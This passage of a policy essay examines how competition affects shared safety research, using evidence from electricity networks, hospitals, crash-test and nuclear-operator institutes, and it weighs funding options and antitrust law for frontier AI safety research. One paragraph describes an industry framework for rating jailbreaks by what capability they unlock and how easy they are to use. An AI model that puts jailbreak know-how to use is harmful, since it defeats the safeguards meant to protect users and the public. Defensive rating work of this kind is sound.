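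No regulator has ever let AI developers add the cost of safety research to customers' bills, and they have competed from the start, so a sudden fall of 78.6% is a poor prediction for AI. In this respect, frontier developers are more like Britain's generators after 1990 than the monopoly before them, and the danger is that they never build up shared long-term research.

AI developers have more reason than electricity generators to invest in some kinds of research. Electricity is the same whoever produces it, so generators compete mainly on price, whereas an AI developer can win customers with a better model. That gives developers a reason to fund research on capabilities and on the kinds of safety that customers notice.

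These cases also involve removing regulation, so they can't show that adding safety rules to an already competitive industry reduces research. If anything, they show that a regulator can increase research by funding it. Ofgem's network companies served different regions, so they could share results without helping a rival, whereas AI developers sharing results from a similar fund would be helping their competitors.

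## What happened to research and unprofitable care when hospitals competed?

Hospitals, unlike Britain's electricity networks, often have rivals nearby. Governments regulate them heavily, and many do work that patients' fees don't fully cover, such as medical research, training doctors and treating people who can't pay.

American hospitals traditionally paid for research and unprofitable care through cross-subsidies, charging some patients more than their care cost and spending the surplus elsewhere. The spread of managed care threatened this surplus, because insurers such as health maintenance organisations (HMOs) steer their patients to chosen hospitals in return for lower prices. Suppose a teaching hospital treats 20,000 insured patients a year and charges $500 more per patient than neighbouring hospitals, which gives it $10 million for research. If insurers threaten to send these patients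 elsewhere, the hospital loses the $10 million whether it cuts its prices to match its neighbours' or lets the patients go.

### Medical research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of the research at American medical schools through grants. *Relationship Between National Institutes of Health Research Awards to US Medical Schools* (Moy and colleagues, 1997) compared grants from 1986 to 1995 at schools in areas with low, medium and high HMO membership. Grants grew at similar rates in all three groups until 1990. After that they grew more slowly at schools in areas with high HMO membership, and by 1995 those schools' loss of share was worth $98 million a year.

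Only 11% of the 115 schools were in the high group, according to the news item *Research dollars avoid mature managed care markets*, so the loss came to about $7.5 million per school. A few schools with unrelated problems could have affected the result. Moy and colleagues also sorted the schools by HMO membership in 1995, at the end of the period. The similar growth before 1990 makes it less likely that the high group had always been weaker, but something else in those areas, such as the local economy, could have changed after 1990. The paper does not establish whether managed care caused the difference.

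Much of the loss came from slower growth in ordinary project grants to clinical departments. This detail supports the idea that managed care caused the loss, because staff in those departments treat patients, so managed care would affect the departments' income first.

Both sides in the dispute had an interest in the answer. The study came from the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents the schools. A spokeswoman for the health insurers' association said that nothing in it "points a finger at managed care".

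The study also shows mainly that research moved between schools, because any share of NIH grants that one school loses goes to others. The $98 million is therefore not a fall in total research, and society may have lost little if the schools that gained share were just as good.

In the same issue of the journal, Campbell, Weissman and Blumenthal reported a survey of medical school faculty. They found that clinical researchers in more competitive markets had published fewer articles, and concluded that competition seemed to hinder clinical research and the careers of young clinical faculty. A survey taken at one time can't rule out that these researchers were already publishing less before managed care arrived.

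A later survey led by Weissman asked more than 2,000 faculty members about "unsponsored" research, which neither the government nor industry pays for. Competition was expected to reduce the money available for it. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *Market Forces and Unsponsored Research in Academic Health Centers*, 72% of faculty did such research in 1996, using surplus income from patients, leftover grant money or their own unpaid time. Internal funds made up 6.1% of research funding at centres in less competitive markets and 2.5% in highly competitive ones.

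For two centres that each spend $100 million on research, this is the difference between $6.1 million and $2.5 million. The sums are small because outside grants pay for most medical research. Another Commonwealth Fund summary puts institutional funding at 4.4% of an estimated $8.5 billion in direct research costs, or about $370 million. But researchers use unsponsored work to develop early ideas into ones that can win grants, so a small cut could reduce grants a few years later. This might explain part of what Moy and colleagues found.

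Competition did not cause a general collapse in research. *Market competition and patient-oriented research* (2001) reports on a survey of 2,336 faculty members at 117 medical schools. Of those who did research with patients, 84% said they had done at least as much in 1996–97 as in the preceding three years, as did 80% of non-clinical researchers. But these figures combine strongly and weakly competitive markets, and the survey would have missed anyone who had already given up research and left.

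### Charity care

Hospitals that treat uninsured patients without payment also need a surplus from other services to cover the cost. Mas argues in *The Effect of Managed Care on Hospitals' Provision of Charity Care* that price competition undermines hospitals' ability to cross-subsidise this care and threatens the survival of those that provide it.

Jonathan Gruber tested the idea in 1994 using data from California, where insurers began negotiating prices with individual hospitals in the 1980s. He found that charity care fell faster in areas with many competing hospitals than in areas dominated by a few. Mann and colleagues found a similar result in California a year later.

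Charity care could have fallen faster in competitive areas and still been more common there. If it fell from 6% of a hospital's work to 4% in a competitive city, and from 4% to 3% in a town with one hospital, the city would still have had more of it. The California studies measured how hospitals responded to a payment change that affected all of them, so they don't show whether adding another hospital would reduce charity care. Competitive areas are also mostly cities, where the number of uninsured people and the help available from public hospitals may have changed for other reasons.

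Frank and Salkever's results from Maryland, where the state regulates hospital prices, imply instead that dividing the same number of beds among more hospitals would increase charity care. Hospitals that can't undercut each other on price may have less reason to drop unprofitable patients.

Hospitals may also leave charity care to one another. *Charity care* (Clement, White and Valdmanis, 2002) found that in California in 1996, for-profit hospitals provided significantly less charity care where non-profit hospitals provided more. This could be free riding, but it could also happen without any decision by the for-profit hospitals, because uninsured patients who go to a non-profit hospital don't go to the for-profit one. Clement and her colleagues also expected price competition to affect for-profit hospitals more, but it didn't.

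### Two English reforms

England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different rules, so researchers can examine the quality of care as well as its quantity.

In 1991 the government made public hospitals compete for contracts from local health authorities, which bought care for the people in their area. Buyers negotiated price and quality with hospitals but had very little information about quality apart from waiting times. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down from 1996, and discouraged it after 1997.

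In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage used these changes to study deaths from heart attacks. Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates but shorter waiting times. The working paper behind the article, *Competition and Quality* (2003), measured competition in three ways, each based on the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. That timing makes a permanent difference between cities and the countryside a less likely explanation for the gap.

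Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives that better technology saved. Propper and her colleagues believe that hospitals neglected quality that buyers couldn't see in order to improve waiting times, which were visible. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts this pattern. The working paper adds that overall quality could still have risen if hospitals also improved other kinds of care. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals had less to gain from treating them well than from improving planned operations, for which buyers could go elsewhere.

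The second reform stopped hospitals competing on price. From 2006 the government set a fixed price for almost every treatment, and family doctors had to offer patients who needed hospital care a choice of five hospitals. Patients could compare waiting times when they booked, and from 2007 they could also see death and infection rates on a government website.

A fixed price can encourage quality because a hospital can attract patients only by being better. If the price is £5,000 and treatment costs £4,000, the hospital earns £1,000 from each extra patient, so it has a reason to spend some of that on better care. If treatment costs £5,500, the hospital would rather have fewer patients, so competition won't encourage it to improve care.

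*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. Every hospital faced the new rules, so there was no control group. The study instead tested whether outcomes improved more where patients had more hospitals within reach. It measured how concentrated each local market was with an index that adds up the squares of the hospitals' shares of patients. If two hospitals have shares of 80% and 20%, the index is 80² + 20², or 6,800. If the shares change to 74% and 26%, it falls by about 10%, to 6,152.

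A 10% fall in the index was associated with a fall of about 2.5% in the heart-attack death rate. Since 13.2% of these patients died, that is a third of a percentage point, or roughly one fewer death a year at an average hospital. Deaths from all causes also fell, though by much less. Patients spent less time in hospital, and spending did not rise.

| | 1990s reform | 2006 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Negotiated | Fixed by the government |
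| Information about quality | Very little, apart from waiting times | Waiting times, then death and infection rates |
| Heart-attack deaths where competition was stronger | Higher | Lower |
| Waiting times where competition was stronger | Shorter | No clear difference |

The comparison suggests that competition improves quality when hospitals can't compete on price and harms it when they can, but the reforms also differed in other ways. Patients had more information in the 2000s, so we can't separate the effect of fixed prices from the effect of better information. A government campaign had already cut waiting times by 2005, so hospitals also had less to gain by sacrificing other care to shorten them.

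Medicare, the American federal insurance programme for older people, also pays hospitals fixed prices, and studies of it have mixed results. Most found that competition improves quality, according to Gaynor and colleagues. Kessler and McClellan, for example, found more heart-attack deaths in concentrated markets. Gowrisankaran and Town used similar methods around Los Angeles and found the opposite.

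### Criticism of the English findings

Allyson Pollock and other critics of the research on the 2006 reform objected in *The Lancet* in 2011 that ambulances take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital. If patients don't choose where to go, a hospital can't attract more of them by saving more lives.

Gaynor and colleagues treat heart-attack deaths as a sign of how well the whole hospital works, because heart patients use much of the same staff and equipment as everyone else. They add that heart-attack patients generally don't choose their hospital, so its death rate is less likely to rise just because sicker patients chose it. This defence of the measure is reasonable, but the mechanism remains uncertain because nobody observed how competition for planned operations improved emergency care.

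The results also depend somewhat on the statistical adjustments. Without adjustments for patients' ages, staffing and local health, the estimated effect on heart-attack deaths in hospital is less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. The effects on deaths from all causes and on total heart-attack deaths, including those after discharge, remain significant.

City hospitals face more competition, but they might also have adopted better treatments sooner for unrelated reasons. Gaynor and colleagues tested for this by pretending that the reform had happened between 2001 and 2003, and found no effect. City hospitals were therefore probably not already improving faster than others, but the test can't rule out something else that began to help them after 2003.

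Patients responded to the reform. Hospitals with low death rates in 2003 gained more patients than those with high rates, and more people travelled past their nearest hospital to reach the ones with low rates. Yet only 45% of patients in an official survey remembered being offered a choice. Bevan and Skellern (2011) reviewed the evidence from both periods in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* and questioned whether it supported the government's plans to extend competition.

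### Extra payments for teaching hospitals

Fixed prices create a problem for hospitals that do more than treat patients. The AAMC, the medical colleges' association, says teaching hospitals cost more to run because they train doctors, treat harder cases, lose money on charity care and introduce new methods of treatment. Patients' bills covered all of this, but insurers looking for the lowest price had no reason to keep paying for it.

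Medicare responds by paying teaching hospitals more. One payment helps with the direct cost of training doctors, including their salaries. Another raises the price of each hospital stay by a fraction that depends on r, the number of trainee doctors per bed:

1.35 × ((1 + r)^0.405 − 1)

A hospital with one trainee for every two beds has an r of 0.5, which increases its payment by about 24%. It gets about $12,400 for a stay that would earn a competing hospital with no trainees $10,000. The teaching hospital can therefore do some costly work without charging other patients more for it.

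The second payment is officially meant to cover the higher cost of treating patients in a teaching hospital. But hospitals don't have to account for how they spend it, so they can also use it for research or charity care.

Critics mainly object to this freedom. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in 2010 that the payments exceeded the measured extra costs of patient care by about $3.5 billion a year. Hospitals may have spent the excess on useful things, but nobody could check. The formula also rewards having trainees rather than doing research, so two hospitals with the same patients and number of trainees get the same increase even if one does no research.

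The payments still protect teaching hospitals from only part of the pressure, because private insurers can negotiate without using Medicare's formula.

### Did hospitals become more alike?

The available evidence mostly suggests that competing hospitals don't offer similar services. Researchers found that California hospitals tended to specialise and to differentiate themselves from similar hospitals after insurers began to negotiate prices. Others found that hospitals across the country specialised more after Medicare introduced fixed prices.

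Medicare applied one payment system to every hospital, and hospitals' services became more specialised. With a fixed price for each kind of case, a hospital earns most from the cases it treats cheaply, which differ between hospitals. A common rule can therefore make firms less alike if it rewards them for their different strengths. It could also lead them all to avoid the same unprofitable patients.

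Competing hospitals may come to respond to financial incentives in similar ways. California's Disproportionate Share Program gives extra payments to hospitals that treat many poor patients. *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals* examines how private non-profit hospitals responded when these incentives changed. Those with many for-profit hospitals nearby responded significantly more than those with few. The non-profit hospitals may have copied their neighbours or had to match them to survive.

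None of these studies measures whether competing hospitals use the same safety procedures or make the same mistakes. That would require comparing things like infection controls, surgical checklists and equipment suppliers before and after competition increased. Specialisation is a poor measure of how much safety practices differ, since a heart hospital and a cancer hospital could follow identical safety rules.

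### Hospitals and AI developers compared

AI developers have the same basic problem as teaching hospitals, because they pay for general safety research partly with income from customers who may not value it. But developers also raise large sums from investors, so lower prices need not affect research as quickly as they would at a hospital that depends on fees.

A research cut might do more damage in AI than in medicine. When one medical school lost NIH grants, another school got the money. Outside funding for AI safety is small, so if a developer closes a research project, there may be nobody to pay for it elsewhere.

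AI developers compete under conditions more like those of English hospitals in the 1990s than in the 2000s. Developers set their own prices, and customers can judge a model's speed and usefulness much more easily than its chance of causing a catastrophe. Publishing better information about safety might help, as it may have in England. But a hospital's death rate concerns the patients who choose it, while AI can also endanger people who aren't customers, and the information would help less with those dangers.

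Fixing the price of AI models would be a poor way to copy the 2006 reform. English hospitals provided similar treatments, and the government could estimate what each treatment cost. AI models change every few months. A developer that couldn't compete on price would also put more effort into whatever customers notice most, which might be capability.

The improvement in English heart-attack care is still somewhat encouraging, because patients couldn't shop around for that care. A developer competing to sell reliable AI agents might likewise improve its monitoring and internal discipline in ways that prevent serious accidents. Such spillover is less likely for research on dangers that products don't yet pose.

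It would also be harder to tell whether safety had improved in AI than in hospitals. Gaynor and colleagues could detect a small change in the death rate by combining data from more than 100 hospitals, which each admitted an average of 361 emergency heart-attack patients a year. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes.

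## How can shared safety research be paid for while developers compete?

Ofgem could let network companies charge customers for research, and Medicare could pay teaching hospitals extra, because governments controlled those prices. No government sets the price of AI models, so money for shared safety research has to come from taxpayers or from developers who would each prefer their rivals to pay. Two American institutes have kept companies paying for shared safety work for decades.

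### Car insurers and crash tests

Car insurers compete for drivers, but they jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings for free. Insurance associations founded it in 1959, and it became an independent research organisation about ten years later. Its staff design the tests, and they buy most of the cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't avoid a test by refusing to cooperate.

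Insurers keep paying mainly because each large one gains more than the institute costs. Suppose the institute costs $50 million a year and prevents $1 billion in claims. An insurer with 15% of the market saves $150 million, at least until competition makes it cut its premiums. It would gain even if it paid the institute's full cost. In the earlier AI example, a developer saved only $40 million from a $100 million project. Insurers also don't sell cars, so a bad rating doesn't embarrass them.

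In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two grades. Carmakers then strengthened their cars, but some mainly on the driver's side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating. The institute soon began to rate both sides. The common test had given many cars the same weakness, and the institute could fix the test because carmakers didn't control it.

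Liability insurers could play this part in AI if the law made developers buy enough cover. But testers can't buy a closed AI model and take it apart, so they would still need the developer's permission or a legal right of access.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They expected the public to blame the whole industry for the next accident, whoever caused it, and the political scientist Joseph Rees later called them "hostages of each other".

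Every US nuclear plant operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and helps pay for it. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants, shares the grades with members' chief executives but not the public, and circulates reports of faults so that other plants can avoid them. Its work is closer to inspection and shared learning than to research. INPO also deliberately makes plants more alike, which is reasonable when one failure is enough to hurt everyone.

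Fear of a shared disaster wasn't always enough to make plant owners act on INPO's criticism. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the federal regulator shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. The plant owners' mutual insurer adds to the pressure by considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

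These pressures may explain why INPO survived the sale of about half of America's reactors to competing owners. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities could leave more easily, lost contributions as its members prepared for competition. AI developers share a reputation much as nuclear operators do, but they have no mutual insurer. The American state laws rely mainly on published plans, audits and fines.

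### Four ways to raise the money

| | Levy on all developers | Required share of spending | Body run by the industry | Public funding or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Every covered developer | Each developer, for its own research | Members | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the questions | A public or independent board | Each developer | Members, or staff they appoint | Public agencies and expert reviewers |
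| Who may use the results | Everyone, if publication is a condition | The developer, unless the law requires publication | Members, or everyone | Usually everyone |
| Easiest way to evade it | Move activity outside whatever the levy counts | Relabel other work as safety | Stay out, or leave | Refuse researchers access to models |
| Likely effect on the range of methods | Wider, if several panels choose | Mixed | Narrower | Wider |

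A levy deals with free riding most directly, because a developer can't leave the funding to its rivals. It could also fund the worthwhile $250 million project that the five developers would together have turned down. Even a low rate would raise a lot. A 1% levy on Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $90 million.

It is hard to decide what to charge the levy on. A developer could avoid a levy on computing by training its models through a foreign affiliate. If the levy is on AI revenue, Google could attribute much of its AI income to search or advertising, an option that a company selling only AI wouldn't have. A developer might also cut its own safety research by the amount it paid, in which case total research wouldn't grow. That might still be an improvement if the fund published results that the developer would have kept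 to itself.

A rule that makes developers spend a set share of their research budgets on safety leaves the money inside each company. The best-known target comes from a 2024 article in *Science*, in which Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The article doesn't describe how a government would enforce the target.

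Spending a third of the research budget on safety would be a very large change. Suppose a developer now spends 6%, the share that Anthropic estimated for its research computing. To reach a third, it would have to cut all other research by 29% within the same budget, or keep that research and increase safety research almost eightfold, from 6% to 47% of its current budget. Finding enough good researchers quickly would be hard, and relabeling other work as safety research would be much easier.

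Five developers choosing their own projects might try more methods than one committee would fund. But they might also all choose work close to their products, or duplicate each other's projects. A law could reduce both problems by counting only published research and grants to outsiders toward the requirement. It could also let developers meet part of the requirement by paying into a shared fund.

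An industry body needs no new tax or spending rule, and its members know which technical problems are urgent. But a developer can benefit from published results without joining, and a large member can threaten to leave if it dislikes a project. Members are also likely to agree most easily on research that embarrasses none of them, so the body will probably support common tests more readily than research suggesting that all the members' training methods are unsafe.

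Public funding suits research that protects people who aren't the developers' customers, since they can pay for it through taxes. Agencies can also fund methods that no company could sell. The main objection is that taxpayers would be paying for work that very rich companies could afford. A newly elected government can also cut the funding. Publicly funded computing helps researchers who can't afford to train or test large models, though it doesn't give them access to companies' closed models.

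### What exists for AI

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is the clearest example of developers jointly funding safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropies, and it has a little over $10 million. In its second round, the fund granted more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025.

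Judging by their titles, at least seven of the 11 projects develop tests or measure what models can do. Two others concern groups of interacting AI systems, one of the subjects that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. So the fund has paid for some research that its members probably wouldn't have done themselves.

The fund has also become less independent of the developers. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until the Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, and it plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems. This may produce useful results sooner, but it leaves less for the long-term work that competing companies are most likely to neglect.

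The Forum also produces common methods itself. In 2026 it released a system for rating "jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The system covers hacking and combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, companies without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on minor ones. The Forum is inviting comments until December 21, 2026 and will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

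The system makes developers' measurements more alike but lets each developer choose its own defences. It could still narrow their attention if they all prioritised the same jailbreaks and the ratings missed something important.

A larger fund combines public and company money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 research projects in eight countries in its first round (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, equal to a fifth of the first round, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. Cummings reported in March 2026 that a second round should open that summer.

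A government institute runs this program, so a company can contribute without controlling which research gets funded. Funding 60 projects should also produce more variety than giving the same money to one laboratory. But the contributions are voluntary, so companies could stop them when money is short. It is too early to judge the projects' findings.

Developers also make grants on their own. In December 2023 OpenAI announced a $10 million programme for outside research on controlling very capable AI, alongside the work of its Superalignment team, which it dissolved five months later. Grants already paid may still support good work after such a change, but researchers can't be sure the company will want to fund them again.

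California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would support safe and ethical AI and give more researchers access to computing. The cluster would preferably be within the University of California, and the consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027. SB 53 does not fund CalCompute, and the CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. As of December 2026, CalCompute is therefore still a plan and does not yet produce research.

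The AI Safety Fund, the first round of the Alignment Project and OpenAI's 2023 programme total roughly $56 million. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 27 hours in early 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because a university researcher costs much less than a frontier training run. Still, a 1% levy on Anthropic's computing spending would have raised more in six months than all three programmes combined.

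### Plans for a self-regulatory body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation, funded by AI companies, that would test the most powerful models before their release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that Hassabis argued industry money would attract top technical staff and pay for enough computing power to run the tests. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-model developers.

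The same month, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. OpenAI then confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

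FINRA is less self-governing than the comparison suggests, because a federal law authorised it and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026) argues that an AI version would also need a law, partly to protect its members from accusations of running a cartel. In September, Congress was divided and President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as hoaxes.

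Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs safety rules but objects to a few companies writing them. Putting independent members on the research body's board would answer part of this objection, but the body might still hesitate to offend the largest developers if they supplied most of its budget.

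In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. INPO's experience with Peach Bottom supports this view.

If every developer had to use the same tester, none could choose a more lenient one, but the tests would miss the same dangers in every developer's models. Testing models before release is also not open-ended research, so the tester would add to safety research only if it spent part of the fees it collected on finding new dangers and published the results.

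### What competition law permits

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts agreements between rivals. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

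The antitrust risk depends on what the developers do together. The table draws on Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Joint activity | Risk under American law |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models; sharing incidents, vulnerabilities and defences | Usually low |
| Joint safety research | Usually low, with extra legal protection available |
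| Setting technical standards | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out rivals |
| Sharing prices, release dates or product plans | High |
| Agreeing to pause or slow development | High; a court could treat it as a restriction on output |
| Agreeing not to undercut each other, so that everyone can afford safety research | Very high; this is price fixing |
| Pausing because a law requires it | None |

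OpenAI and Anthropic have already done some of the safer work. In 2025 each ran its own tests on the other's public models. This was a good way to share the benefits of testing without making tests more alike, because each company's models faced a second, different set of tests. Felstead suggests that the companies may have avoided testing unreleased models because of antitrust concerns. They may also have had commercial secrets to protect.

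The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures. It also lets companies that notify the government in advance limit the damages they would owe if they lost an antitrust case. A losing defendant normally pays three times the harm it caused, so $100 million in harm would cost $300 million. A venture that had given notice would pay $100 million.

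*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* finds that the statute would probably protect joint work on attacking models or measuring their robustness. It would probably not protect an agreement to pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. According to the paper, a developer that pauses alone, without any agreement, takes little antitrust risk, but a contract in which several developers promise to pause if one model fails a test is much riskier. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who tells every developer to pause when any model fails, are still risky because one company's failed test stops another's work. However, objective tests and an independent auditor would help the companies argue that the rule of reason should apply.

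An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, even though the engineers said that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Companies can also use joint research to delay improvements. In 1969 the American government accused carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them, and the companies settled without admitting it.

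Similarly, Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition but, under certain conditions, allows those whose benefits to consumers and technical progress outweigh the harm. An exemption covers joint research by competitors whose combined market share is at most 25%. The leading AI developers might exceed that together, and would then have to show that their project met Article 101's conditions.

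In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million over talks with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the talks. The carmakers were allowed to work together on a system for cleaning diesel exhaust, but they broke competition law by agreeing not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. Under the same principle, AI developers could probably build a safety test together, but they would break competition law if they agreed that none of them would do more than the test required.

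Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, likewise thinks that careful discussions of common safety standards may be lawful in the EU if they don't keep new competitors out. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) raises the problem that an American exemption wouldn't change European law.

### Requests for an exemption

In guidelines issued in 2000, the American agencies promised not to challenge most research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as substitutes. With five similar developers, this promise would have covered a collaboration between two of them but not three. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and by July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

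On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

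Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance, which since 2014 has assured companies that they can share technical information about threats. He also offered to meet any frontier developer but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

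Critics think the companies are asking for more than safety requires. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about it for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and they most often answered that developers need guidance but no exemption. One expert pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

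Guidance would not remove all the risk, because customers and competitors can sue even when the government approves. On September 18, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of agreeing to slow AI development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The complaint relies on Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it. Public support is weak evidence of an agreement, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious.

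Antitrust law gives developers little reason to hold back from shared safety research. They can already pool money, publish methods and test one another's models at fairly low legal risk, and a levy or spending requirement imposed by law would not be an agreement between them. Developers who are still worried can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific research fund. The department could approve that request much more easily than a general request to slow development together.
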